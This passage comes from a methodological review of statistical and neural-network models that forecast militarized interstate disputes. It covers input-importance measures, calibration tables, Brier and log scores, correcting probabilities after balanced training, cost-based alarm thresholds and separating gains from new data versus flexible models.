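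They ranked the support vector machine's inputs by single-input AUC instead. Contiguity came first (0.728), followed by distance (0.681), major power (0.679), capability (0.651), democracy (0.567), trade (0.530) and alliances (0.513). A separate ranking table in Habtemariam's thesis puts alliances second, which contradicts these figures and looks like a mistake.

Results from changing all the inputs at once are also fragile. *Modeling and Controlling Interstate Conflict* (Marwala and Lagazio, 2007) reports that a network with every input at its minimum gave a 52% chance of conflict, and that raising any one of five inputs to its maximum changed the forecast to peace. Marwala and colleagues report that only democracy or trade could do this, although their networks had exactly the same table of hits and errors. The starting point of 52% is so close to the threshold that a small change in the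 network, or in what counts as a minimum, could reverse the forecast. The posted manuscript of the later paper still has a query beside the 52% about whether the value holds in the new analysis.

### Weights, small changes and zeros

Lagazio and Russett used three measures of influence on their Cold War network.

Their "general influence" comes from the size of the weights. If wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden curve j, and vⱼ is the weight from that curve to the output, the measure is

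Σⱼ |vⱼ| × (|wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ|) ÷ Σⱼ |vⱼ|.

This measure divides each curve's outer weight among the inputs in proportion to their inner weights. For the dispute output, trade scored 0.173, democracy 0.160, international organizations 0.154, distance 0.142, alliances 0.136, capability 0.131, contiguity 0.066 and major power 0.038. Its use of absolute values is a weakness, because two identical curves with outer weights of 5 and −5 both count in full even though they cancel out in the forecast. Lagazio and Russett call the measure approximate because it ignores how inputs depend on one another.

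"Specific influence" is the average percentage change in the output when one input is raised for every training case by 0.1, 0.3 and then 0.5 standard deviations. Trade (23.8%) and democracy (21.3%) again came first, followed by distance (15.6%), international organizations (12.8%) and capability (12.4%). Small changes keep most cases closer to real dyads than extreme settings do, although a change of half a standard deviation is meaningless for a yes-or-no input such as contiguity.

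Beck and colleagues conjectured that an input matters only for the few dyads already at high risk, a pattern that the average effect would hide. Radean and Beger (2025) advise researchers in *Not so average after all* to report the effect for each case, particularly when the cases are meaningful in themselves, as countries are. For a neural network that forecasts disputes, this would mean plotting each dyad's change in probability against its original risk.

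The "relation factor" was meant to find inputs that enable other inputs to have an effect. Lagazio and Russett "switched off" an input by setting all its test values to zero, and do not mention refitting the network. The hit rate fell from 82.4% to 0% without trade, 6.5% without democracy, 41.8% without distance and 52.5% without capability.

They interpret these falls as a loss of accuracy, but correct forecasts of peace also rose, from 72.2% to 100% without trade and to 94.7% without democracy. Raising the threshold would likewise produce fewer hits and more correct forecasts of peace. Comparing AUCs could show whether the model ranked cases less well or whether only this balance shifted, but the chapter reports only the two rates.

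The result also depends on what zero means. Lagazio and Russett had rescaled each input to have a mean of zero, so setting trade to zero probably gave every dyad the average amount of trade. If a few dyads trade heavily and most trade little, that average is more than a typical dyad trades, and the network would forecast fewer disputes. If zero had meant no trade, the result would contradict their theory, because it would imply that dyads with no trade never have disputes.

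The relation factor is also weak support for their claim that low democracy had a stronger effect before 1946, because switching off the democracy variable removed 94% of the hits in the earlier period and 92% in the Cold War.

### Relevance priors

Marwala and Lagazio ranked the inputs to their Bayesian networks using penalties learned during training, a method called automatic relevance determination. As in the 2000 network, each input h has its own penalty αₕ, which is large if the input contributes little, so they used its inverse, 1/αₕ, as a measure of relevance. Trade ranked highest, followed by capability, democracy and alliances. Contiguity, distance and major power were lower and close together.

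But the ranking depends on the units. If a researcher multiplies all the values of an input by ten, the network can make the same forecasts with weights a tenth as large, and 1/αₕ falls to about a hundredth of what it was. Marwala and Lagazio rescaled all the inputs to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't solve the problem for a variable like trade. If a few dyads trade far more than the others, most values are crowded near zero, and the network can only tell them apart with large weights. Trade could rank first partly because of this crowding.

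Lagazio and Marwala's *Assessing different bayesian neural network models for militarized interstate dispute* (2006) compared two ways of fitting such networks, a Gaussian approximation and a simulation method called hybrid Monte Carlo. The two methods did not differ significantly in performance and gave similar patterns of influence. The article describes a "strong dynamic feedback loop" between democracy and trade. A network that forecasts this year's disputes from last year's conditions can show that the effect of trade depends on democracy, but not that either one changes the other, because neither is an outcome in the model.

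### Reliance and cause

The table compares four of the tests. Its last two columns show losses in correctly forecast disputes as a share of the original hits.

| Input | Fall in AUC when removed (Marwala and colleagues) | AUC alone (Habtemariam and colleagues) | Hits lost at peaceful extreme (Habtemariam and colleagues) | Hits lost at zero (Lagazio and Russett) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 0.029 | 0.530 | 7% | 100% |
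| Capability ratio | 0.026 | 0.651 | 99% | 36% |
| Democracy | 0.025 | 0.567 | 100% | 92% |
| Alliances | 0.017 | 0.513 | 20% | 24% |
| Distance | 0.012 | 0.681 | 31% | 49% |
| Contiguity | 0.006 | 0.728 | 45% | 7% gained |
| Major power | 0.003 | 0.679 | 3% | 10% |

The three inputs that predict best alone matter least when removed, as expected if they overlap. The disagreement over trade is harder to explain. Some of it comes from the tests, but the networks may also differ. Two networks can have nearly equal AUCs but rely on different inputs, in which case a ranking of inputs applies only to the fitted network it came from. HCSS's *Catching the trigger*, a study of event data, also reports that importance scores gave no robust indication of which variables mattered most.

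A control experiment by Marwala and colleagues suggests that their network differed from Habtemariam's, although the AUCs were similar (0.82 and 0.81). They took the 286 disputes that their network had forecast correctly and searched for a new value of one input that would change each forecast to peace. Changing only trade or only capability worked for all 286, changing democracy for 90% and changing alliances for 77%. In Habtemariam's network, treating every pair of states as allied changed the forecast to peace for only 20% of the correctly forecast disputes. Unless the search tried values other than the two an alliance can have, the two networks must have treated alliances very differently.

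Marwala and colleagues conclude that these conflicts "could have been avoided", but the experiment shows only that the network's forecasts would have changed. If firms trade less because they expect trouble between two governments, a subsidy that restored trade would not resolve the quarrel. Measuring trade a year earlier does not rule out this possibility, because a quarrel can last for years before it leads to a threat of force.

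Ablation has the same limit. A clear fall in AUC after an input is removed is evidence that this model, with these other inputs, forecasts better when it has that input. It does not show that changing the input would prevent disputes. If AUC does not fall, the input may still have an effect. For example, if democracy reduced disputes only by increasing trade, a model that included trade would forecast just as well without democracy, even though democracy would be a cause of peace.

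The policy value of the control experiment is also doubtful because 6,851 of the network's 7,137 warnings were false alarms, and a government would not have known which warnings were correct. Marwala and colleagues acknowledge that acting on all of them would waste resources, and suggest ignoring low-confidence warnings. They also note that capability changes over decades, which makes it a poor tool for stopping a dispute next year.

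### Significant variables and poor measures

Most conflict research judges variables by statistical significance instead of ablation. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argue that this has produced many significant results about civil war but little accurate guidance on where the next one will start. They compare significance with predictive power and warn that relying on significance alone can distort researchers' view of what matters most. They add that policy advice is usually based on the significant variables, regardless of how well the models predict.

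The two standards can lead to different conclusions because statistical significance depends on the amount of data. In a hypothetical set of 28,000 dyad-years, 500 disputes occur in the half with some characteristic and 400 in the half without it. The difference in risk, 3.6% compared with 2.9%, has a z of about 3.4, so it would arise by chance in less than one in a thousand samples. The characteristic may be a real influence on disputes, but its AUC alone is only 0.529, so it barely helps to forecast which dyads will fight.

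An input may also contribute little because it measures its subject badly. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the standard capability ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes. They used machine learning to build a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same underlying data. They report that it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better.

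The finding concerns outcomes, meaning how disputes end, so it is compatible with the 0.026 that the capability ratio added to the AUC for onsets. The ratio can predict poorly who will prevail and still help identify dyads in which the weaker side avoids a confrontation. Removing the ratio from a model tests only that measure of power, and the same raw data on population, industry and armed forces might contribute much more in another form.

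The choice of measure can also change conclusions about when disputes begin. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their new score, their result contradicted the original finding. *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, PoliSciData's short summary of their article, reports that conflict was most likely when the state with fewer benefits was much stronger than the other.

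## Checking the probabilities and setting an alarm threshold by cost

If a model gives each of 1,000 dyads a 10% chance of a dispute, a threshold of 0.50 produces a forecast of peace for all of them. But if the probabilities are right, about 100 of those dyads will have a dispute. Beck and colleagues used this example to explain why a forecast table is not enough and why they also checked calibration, which is how well their models' probabilities matched what happened. A government needs calibrated probabilities to weigh the consequences of a warning against those of a missed dispute, because a good ranking alone doesn't show how likely a dispute is.

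### Building a calibration table

To check calibration, a researcher sorts the test cases into bins by predicted probability, then compares the mean forecast in each bin with the share of cases in that bin that had a dispute. The table shows this comparison for an invented model and 2,500 dyad-years.

| Predicted probability | Cases | Mean forecast | Disputes expected | Disputes observed | Observed share |
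|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 2,200 | 1.5% | 33 | 35 | 1.6% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 250 | 16% | 40 | 37 | 15% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 30 | 40% | 12 | 11 | 37% |
| Above 0.50 | 20 | 70% | 14 | 9 | 45% |

In the first three rows, the predictions match the outcomes well. In the last row, the model predicted 14 disputes, but only 9 occurred. If the probabilities were accurate and the cases independent, a result that low would have about a 2% chance, so the model probably overstates the danger for the dyads it rates most dangerous. This calculation requires the number of cases in each bin.

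The choice of bins matters when disputes are rare. Here 88% of the cases fall in the lowest bin, which groups forecasts of 0.1% with forecasts of 9%. Ten bins with equal numbers of cases, which medical researchers often use, would put 250 cases in the top bin and group forecasts of 70% with forecasts of 15%. For disputes, narrow bins near zero and wider ones at higher probabilities work better.

### The calibration plot of the 2000 study

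Beck and colleagues used bins 0.1 wide for both models. In the training years, 1947 to 1985, the network's mean forecasts were close to the observed shares, even in the high bins. The logit model's mean forecasts were reasonably close up to about 0.25 and much less accurate above that.

Some of the agreement in the training years is automatic. A logit's constant is set where the slope of the log-likelihood is zero, which requires

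Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

The logit's probabilities add up to the number of disputes in the training set however poor the model is, so only new data can show whether their overall level is right. They could still be wrong within particular bins, as they were in the high-probability bins.

In the test years, 1986 to 1989, both models were well calibrated in the lower bins. The logit's two highest points had fit poorly in the training years but now fit well, and Beck and colleagues attributed this to luck. The network noticeably overestimated conflict in its high bins. Beck and colleagues considered these errors fairly small because those bins held few cases, but they left error bars off the plot to keep it readable.

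The counts of hits and false alarms allow a rough check on whether chance could explain the overestimate. In the training years, 73% of the dyad-years with forecasts above 0.50 had a dispute, so their mean forecast was presumably near 73%. If the mean was also 73% for the 28 test cases above 0.50, about 20 of them should have had disputes, but 14 did. The chance of 14 or fewer would be below 1%, before allowing for any error in the 73%. But if the mean forecast was only 60%, the expected number would be about 17, and 14 would be unremarkable. The overestimate was therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

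### The Brier score and the log score

A calibration table has many numbers, and a researcher comparing models often wants one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a dispute and 0 for peace. Lower is better. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

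log score = (1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

The log score is always zero or negative, and higher is better. It equals the log-likelihood that King and Zeng give for the logit, divided by the number of cases, so fitting a logit means finding the coefficients with the best log score on the training set.

Both scores reward honest probabilities. Suppose that a dispute has a true chance q and the forecaster reports p. The expected Brier score is

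q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. The expected log score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p equals q, where the expected score is highest.

The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property. If the probability of a dispute is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q). When q is 0.30, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of zero has one of 0.30. Choosing models by this score would therefore favour those that understate the risk of disputes. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for the forecast of zero.

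The scores need a baseline, because rare events make almost any cautious forecast look good. For 1986 to 1989, with 84 disputes in 2,482 dyad-years, the base rate is 3.38%. Giving every dyad that probability yields a Brier score of

0.0338 × (1 − 0.0338) ≈ 0.033.

A forecaster in 1985 could not have known the base rate of the next four years, but using the training years' 4.2% instead would have raised the score by less than 0.0001. A forecast of zero for every dyad scores 0.034. A model that scores 0.033 on these data has shown no skill, even though its average squared error is small. On the log score, with natural logarithms, a model must score above −0.148 to show skill.

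Improvements on a Brier score of 0.033 will also look small. Suppose a forecaster gives the network's 28 flagged cases a probability of 0.50 and all the others 0.029, the observed share of disputes in each group. The score falls from 0.0327 to 0.0302, an improvement of about 8%. If the forecaster gives the 28 cases 0.73 instead, the score is 0.0308, so overstating the probability loses about a quarter of the improvement.

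When all the cases in a bin share one forecast, the Brier score splits into three parts:

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a dispute and 0 for no dispute. If cases with the same forecast are grouped together, the score equals (average squared gap between forecast and observed share) − (average squared gap between observed share and base rate) + (base rate × (1 − base rate)). The observed share is the fraction of cases in a group that became disputes, the base rate is that fraction across all cases, and both averages are taken over cases.

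Each average counts every case once. For the forecast of 0.73, the parts are 0.0006 − 0.0025 + 0.0327. The first measures poor calibration, and the second how well the model separates risky cases from safe ones. Reporting both shows whether a model performed worse because it ranked dyads badly or because its probabilities were too high.

The log score is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities. If the true chance of a dispute is 1% and a model's forecast is 0.1%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.00008, which is negligible even next to the baseline of 0.033. The expected log score worsens by 0.014, almost a tenth of its baseline. If a dispute occurs in a dyad whose forecast probability was exactly zero, the log score becomes infinitely bad. The log score is therefore the better check on whether a model distinguishes remote risks from negligible ones,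 while the Brier score is less sensitive to a few surprises, including disputes that coders recorded by mistake.

### Returning probabilities to the true base rate

If a model is trained on equal numbers of disputes and non-disputes, its predicted probabilities will be poorly calibrated unless the researcher corrects for the balancing. In Lagazio and Russett's Cold War data, balancing inflates the predicted odds of a dispute by a factor of about 30.

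King and Zeng give the correction for a logit. If τ is the share of disputes in the population and ȳ their share in the training set, the researcher subtracts

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

from the constant and leaves the other coefficients alone. With equal numbers of disputes and peaceful cases, ȳ/(1 − ȳ) is 1, and the corrected probability is

p* = pτ / [pτ + (1 − p)(1 − τ)].

Suppose the model gives a dyad a probability of 0.80 when 3.2% of all cases are disputes. The odds are 0.80/0.20, or 4. Multiplying them by 0.032/0.968 gives 0.132, which corresponds to a probability of 0.132/1.132, or about 0.12.

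| Probability after balanced training | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8% |
| 0.50 | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 77% |

The correction leaves the AUC unchanged, because a higher probability before it is still a higher probability after it.

Lagazio and Russett knew of this method but thought it nearly impossible to apply to a network, because a network's information is spread over many weights, so they relied on their validation set instead. But a researcher can apply the formula to the network's output without adjusting those weights. In a network with one S-shaped output curve, this is equivalent to changing only the constant in the outer sum.

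The formula needs the right base rate. King and Zeng point out that this is easy to find for past conflicts, since the conflicts are listed and the dyads can be counted. For future years, the base rate must itself be forecast. If disputes fell to 1% of cases, the 0.80 would correspond to about 4%, not 12%. The formula also assumes that the model is accurate for the balanced data. If the model has the wrong functional form, King and Zeng's alternative, which weights the training cases to match their true proportions, can work better.

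The omission affected forecasts by the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics working as consultants to the US Central Intelligence Agency. The Task Force forecast the collapse of central governments rather than interstate disputes, and it trained its model on all the failures and a random sample of the other cases. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng 2001) found that the published probabilities were too large and the claims about forecasting performance exaggerated. *State Failure*, a blog post by King (2005), gives two examples: Brazil's reported probability of 0.72 should have been 0.11, and Somalia's 0.45 should have been 0.04. Both corrections divide the odds by about 20, as expected if only the base rate was wrong. Brazil still ranks above Somalia, but its probability of collapse is now below one half.

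### What rebalancing does to calibration

Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers often balance their data before predicting a rare disease. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained models with and without balancing on ten clinical data sets covering more than 600,000 patients, and tested them on data with the natural share of cases. In one data set, 4.0% of 45,431 people had undiagnosed diabetes. Discarding healthy people until the two groups were equal left the AUC of a boosted-tree model at 0.83, so it ranked patients as well as before, but its Brier score worsened from 0.027 to 0.184. If 4% of the test cases had diabetes, giving everyone a probability of 4% would have scored 0.038, far better than the balanced model.

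The same study also fitted a line relating the true log-odds to the predicted ones. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The balanced diabetes model had an intercept of −3.42 and a slope of 0.82. The base-rate formula predicts a shift of ln(0.04/0.96), or −3.2, so most of the miscalibration seems to come from the change in base rate, which the formula can correct.

Balancing rarely improved the ranking. The one clear exception in Andersen and colleagues was a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where discarding cases raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. Even there, the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118 and the precision-recall area fell. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) had already found the same pattern in simulations of logistic regression. Balancing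 led the models to overstate risks and did not raise the AUC, and any improvement in the hit rate could also have been achieved by lowering the threshold. In research on state failure, Kennedy (2015) compared the task force's type of sampling with several other methods and found no measurable advantage in prediction.

Researchers disagree about how easy it is to correct the probabilities after resampling. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested tree-based models on five data sets. On the most unbalanced, with 70 common cases for every rare one, discarding common cases raised the average gap between forecast and observed frequency from 0.008 to 0.395. Then refitting the probabilities to the outcomes removed the damage and lowered AUC by only 0.002. The base-rate formula also worked, except after SMOTE, which invents new rare cases by interpolating between real ones and so changes what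 the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which refitting did not always work. None of the 71 empirical studies it examined reported any measure of calibration.

For disputes, the case for balancing is weak when the data already exist. King and Zeng recommended collecting all the conflicts and a sample of the peaceful cases mainly to save money on gathering new variables. They wrote that researchers should use as many peaceful cases as they can get if these cost nothing. Lagazio and Russett already had all 26,845 peaceful cases, so they could have avoided the distortion by training on the full data and lowering the threshold.

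### From costs to a threshold

How far to lower it depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, both measured against making the right decision. If a dyad has a probability p of a dispute, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM. Warning is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, that is, when

p > F / (F + M).

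If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The usual threshold of 0.50 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

The cost of a miss is only the damage that acting on a warning would have prevented, minus the cost of acting. Suppose sending mediators costs 1 unit whether or not a dispute was coming, and prevents 20 units of damage on average when one was. A false alarm then costs 1 and a miss costs 20 − 1 = 19, which gives the threshold of 0.05. If mediation prevents only a quarter as much damage, a miss costs 5 − 1 = 4 and the threshold rises to 0.20. Most militarized disputes fall far short of war, and governments cannot prevent all of them, so the severity of war alone does not justify a very low threshold.

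The rule depends only on costs, so a government can set its threshold before anyone fits a model. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, a study of early-warning models for financial crises, compared this approach with the common practice of searching past data for the threshold that would have worked best. Thresholds chosen from past data kept changing as new data arrived, while those set in advance were stable and did as well or better on new cases. The study also proposed including the costs when fitting the model.

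Balanced training sets an alarm threshold unintentionally. Lagazio and Russett's effective threshold of 3.2% is right if a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, but they did not argue for that ratio. At the natural base rate, their network gives about ten false alarms for each hit, so using it is better than never warning only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule also works only if the probabilities are accurate near the threshold. The network's overstatement above 0.50 hardly affects a government with a threshold of 0.05, since it would warn about those dyads anyway. It needs to know whether disputes occur in about 5% of the dyads given a 5% forecast, but the lowest bin in the 2000 plot runs from 0 to 0.1, which is too wide to show this.

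### The 14 hits and 14 false alarms

The cost rule lets us compare the forecasts in the 2000 study by total cost. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the network's 14 false alarms and 70 misses in the test years cost 14F + 70M, and the logit's 84 misses cost 84M. The table gives both totals as multiples of F.

| Cost of a miss | Correct threshold | Network at 0.50 | Logit at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
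| 1 | 0.50 | 84 | 84 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 294 | 336 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 1,344 | 1,596 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 6,944 | 8,316 |

At equal costs the two models tie, and the comparison is fair because 0.50 is the right threshold for both. In every other row both models use the wrong threshold, so the network's apparent advantage there is not a fair comparison. In the last row the threshold is so far off that warning about all 2,482 dyad-years would have cost 2,398, about a third as much as the network's forecasts.

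If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the logit's alarm threshold should be a predicted probability of 0.05. Suppose the logit then gave 400 warnings and caught 50 disputes (both numbers are invented). Its 350 false alarms and 34 misses would cost 350 + 34 × 19 = 996, compared with the network's 1,344. But a fair comparison would also move the network's threshold to 0.05, which might lower its cost to 900, below the logit's, or only to 1,050, still above it.

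Beck and colleagues maintained that no threshold would bring the logit close to the network. A researcher could test that claim by refitting both models to the archived data and comparing their hits and false alarms at thresholds of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. The network's advantage might be large at 0.20, where its high probabilities for recent rivals still matter, and negligible at 0.01, where the two models' forecasts are very similar.

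## Telling gains from better data apart from gains from flexible models

Beck and colleagues gave their network and their logit the same seven inputs, so the inputs cannot explain why one model predicted better than the other. Many later studies changed the inputs and the model together. If a researcher adds news reports to the usual inputs, replaces the logit with a random forest and gets a higher AUC, the gain could come from the news reports, the random forest or the combination of the two.

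### Four models on the same cases

To find out which, the researcher can fit four models and score them all on the same test cases. The AUCs below are invented.

| | Old inputs | Old and new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple model** | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| **Flexible model** | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The new inputs add 0.04 to the simple model, and flexibility adds 0.01 with the old inputs. Making both changes adds 0.08, which is 0.03 more than the sum of the two. This extra part is the interaction:

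(0.88 − 0.84) − (0.81 − 0.80) = 0.03.

A positive interaction means that the flexible model used information in the new inputs that the simple model could not. For example, reports of troop movements might indicate danger only between neighbours with a territorial quarrel. The interaction can also be negative. A list of known rivalries may give a logit much of the information that a network had already extracted from contiguity and recent disputes. Each change then improves the forecasts on its own, but making both changes improves them little more than making either one.

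If a study reports only the top-left and bottom-right cells, readers see a gain of 0.08 but can't tell how much comes from the new inputs and how much from the forest. Crediting the forest with the whole gain would be wrong in this example, since a logit with the new inputs achieves half of it.

The simple model has to be a strong one, such as the penalized logit among the baselines. New inputs tend to cover fewer countries and years than old ones, so the researcher must rescore the old-input models on the smaller set of cases.

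The interaction is harder to measure than an ordinary gap because it combines the errors of four AUCs instead of two. The 2000 test set has 84 disputes, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors of any two models correlate at 0.8, the standard error is about 0.019 for a gap and 0.027 for the interaction. An interaction of 0.03 would then be indistinguishable from zero.

### New inputs in simple models

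The usual inputs contain nothing about what two countries disagree over. Contiguity makes fighting easier and democracy may restrain it, but neither gives a government a reason to fight. Gleditsch and Ward (2013), in *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future*, argue that most conflict models forecast badly because they leave out the issues in dispute. They used data on specific contentious issues, such as territorial claims, and on attempts to manage them, and report strong support for the idea that this information improves forecasts of new cases. They compared inputs within one type of model, which leaves open whether a flexible model would have gained more.

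In *A Bayesian Forecasting Model of International Conflict*, Williford and Atkinson (2020) forecast disputes for the same countries and period, but instead added the yearly percentage change in the two countries' relative capabilities. In theory, a declining state may prefer to fight while it is still strong, and a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it is stronger.

Their model is a logit with a Cauchy prior on each coefficient, which pulls weak coefficients towards zero but still allows a few large ones. They fitted it to 255 disputes and 255 peaceful dyad-years from the Western Hemisphere up to 1989, then tested it on 3,900 dyad-years from 1990 to 2001, which included 33 dispute onsets. At a threshold of 0.50, the model caught 27 of the 33 and gave 325 false alarms, about twelve for every hit. Its AUC was 0.94.

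The model's probabilities were much worse than its ranking. Williford and Atkinson take their Brier score of 0.11 as evidence of strong performance, but only 0.85% of the test cases were disputes, so assigning every pair a probability of 0.85% would have scored a much better 0.008. The likely cause is the balanced training set, and the base-rate correction would remove most of the error.

The evidence for the new input is weak. Williford and Atkinson report that a model without it forecast the same number of disputes in the test years but gave more false alarms. They do not say how many more, and they give no AUC for that model. The input's coefficient was 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.62. The study compares simple models with and without the new input, but only at one threshold.

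They also list several disputes that their model predicted and Gleditsch and Ward's missed. But they report that their model gave substantially more false alarms, and a model that predicts disputes more often will usually catch more of them. The two models also used different inputs, so the comparison cannot show what produced the extra hits.

Much of the AUC of 0.94 may come from one input, the number of previous disputes between the two countries. Its coefficient was 2.52, while the coefficients of all other inputs were below 1 in absolute value. With the scaling Williford and Atkinson used, a rise of two standard deviations in previous disputes multiplies the odds of a new dispute by about 12. Ranking pairs of countries by their past disputes alone might come close to 0.94, but the article does not include that baseline.

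### The one study with all four cells

Cranmer and Desmarais varied both the inputs and the model in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* They forecast which states would start a conflict with which others in each year from 1979 to 2001. The old set of inputs had eight standard variables, including joint democracy, trade, distance and contiguity.

The new inputs came entirely from the record of earlier conflicts, including those with third countries. One, "flow", multiplies the number of conflicts that the first state recently started by the number in which the second was the target. Another counts the countries that both states have fought. A third records whether the two belong to the same cluster of states that fight one another unusually often. They require no data on trade or regimes, and Cranmer and Desmarais propose such a model as a standard baseline for any outcome that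 researchers observe over time.

They fitted four kinds of model to the old inputs, the new inputs, and both together: a plain logit, an elastic net, boosted trees with a single split each, and a neural network with one hidden layer. An elastic net is a regression with two penalties. One shrinks all the coefficients, and the other can set the least useful ones to exactly zero. It is a version of the penalized logit missing from the 2000 study.

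The elastic net did best overall, followed by the boosted trees and then the neural network. There is no sign in these data that a network improves on a penalized regression with the same inputs. Cranmer and Desmarais do not place the plain logit in this ranking, and they warn that the confidence intervals overlap, especially for the area under the precision-recall curve.

Overlapping intervals are a weak test here because all the models forecast the same 23 years. A more informative test would take the difference between two models' scores in each year and resample those differences.

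Whether the new inputs helped depends on the measure. Models that used only conflict history had a higher precision-recall area than models that used only the standard inputs, and adding the standard inputs to conflict history usually lowered it. The elastic net, however, had a higher AUC with only the standard inputs than with only conflict history.

Ties probably explain much of this reversal. Most pairs of states have no recent conflicts, so their history gives a model little to rank them by. Suppose that 60% of new conflicts are between states with a violent record, which the model puts at the top of its list, and 40% are among the many pairs with no record, which it cannot order. The AUC is then about

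0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8,

however well the model orders the top of the list. Distance and contiguity can separate pairs that have never fought, which raises the AUC but hardly affects the most dangerous cases. An office with time for 30 pairs would prefer the conflict history, and a researcher interested in first-time disputes would prefer the standard inputs.

The best model was an elastic net that used only five years of conflict history. Its precision-recall area was slightly over 0.07. This is an average of precision, so it doesn't mean that the model correctly predicts about 7% of conflicts, as Cranmer and Desmarais interpret it. A random ranking would have scored well under 0.01, so the model did at least seven times better than chance. The model's score is probably a little too high, because they tried 36 combinations of inputs, models and periods of history, and the highest of 36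 scores is partly due to luck.

Cranmer and Desmarais also compared the elastic net's coefficients with those of the plain logit. The penalty regularly removed trade, defensive alliances, major-power status, the capability ratio and joint democracy, while contiguity and several measures of conflict history remained. Marwala and colleagues, by contrast, found that trade, capability and democracy mattered most to their network and contiguity very little. Their network had no inputs for past disputes, so trade and democracy may have acted as proxies for past rivalries. The penalty may also have removed some inputs because they overlapped with one it kept.

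### News reports in flexible models

Inputs such as distance, alliances and regime type change slowly, so they cannot show that a quarrel has worsened this month. In his master's thesis, *Catching the trigger?*, Jasper Herlé tested whether news reports could provide that information. His models used 11 slow-changing inputs and 268 counts of news events between the two countries in the previous month, one for each type of event, such as a visit, a criticism or the use of force. A computer program had coded these events from news stories.

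The full data covered 4,173,840 dyad-months from 1995 to 2014. Herlé kept nearly all the dyad-months with a dispute and an equal number without one, 9,736 in total, and set aside a random third for testing. He fitted random forests and boosted trees with and without the news counts. He rejected linear models partly because the inputs overlap, but a penalized logit can handle overlapping inputs and would have allowed the same comparison for a simple model with little extra work.

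The thesis concludes that the news counts did not improve forecasts of dispute onset and may have made them slightly worse. The random forest's results are less clear than this conclusion suggests.

| Random forest, dispute onset | Slow-changing inputs | With news counts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.678 | 0.748 |
| Average precision | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| F2 at a threshold of 0.50 | 0.254 | 0.114 |

The thesis relies mainly on F2, which combines precision with the hit rate and gives the hit rate more weight. F2 fell by more than half, but it was calculated at a threshold of 0.50, which is a poor choice when onsets make up less than a tenth of the cases. The ranking improved, with AUC rising by 0.07. With 268 onsets in the test set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the rise is probably not due to chance.

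Even so, the higher AUC may not mean that news gives early warning of disputes. The 8,906 cases without an onset include 4,038 later months of disputes that had already begun. The forest can use reports of fighting in the previous month to identify these later months as non-onsets. Dropping them, as Beck and colleagues dropped later years, would show whether the news counts help distinguish new disputes from peace.

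The models did far better at forecasting whether a dispute would be under way. The random forest's AUC was 0.992 without the news counts and 0.986 with them. These scores are hard to interpret because months were assigned to the training and test sets at random. The data contain about six months of dispute for each onset, so most dispute months in the test set had other months of the same dispute in the training set. The peaceful cases came from all over the world, and many were probably easy to predict.

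Herlé names the artificially balanced test set as one of the study's main limits. The balance greatly raises precision, the share of warnings that are correct. With the news counts, the forest missed 46 of 1,616 dispute months, and its accuracy of 96.7% implies about 60 false alarms among 1,597 peaceful months, for a precision of 96%. In the full data, about 17,400 pairs of countries are at peace in a typical month. The same error rates would produce about 650 false alarms and 20 hits a month, a precision of 3%.

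The thesis describes its AUC as a slight improvement on that of an earlier random forest by Stodola and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.939. But that study used politically relevant dyads and whole years, so the two AUCs are not comparable.

The next table sets these studies beside the 2000 comparison.

| Study | Inputs compared | Models compared | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | None | Logit, additive model, network | Old inputs, both rows |
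| Gleditsch and Ward | With and without contentious issues | None | Both columns, one row |
| Williford and Atkinson | With and without changes in capability | None | Both columns, simple row |
| *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* | Standard inputs, conflict history, both | Logit, elastic net, boosted trees, network | All four |
| HCSS | With and without news counts | Random forest, boosted trees | Both columns, flexible row |

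### Deep networks and other kinds of violence

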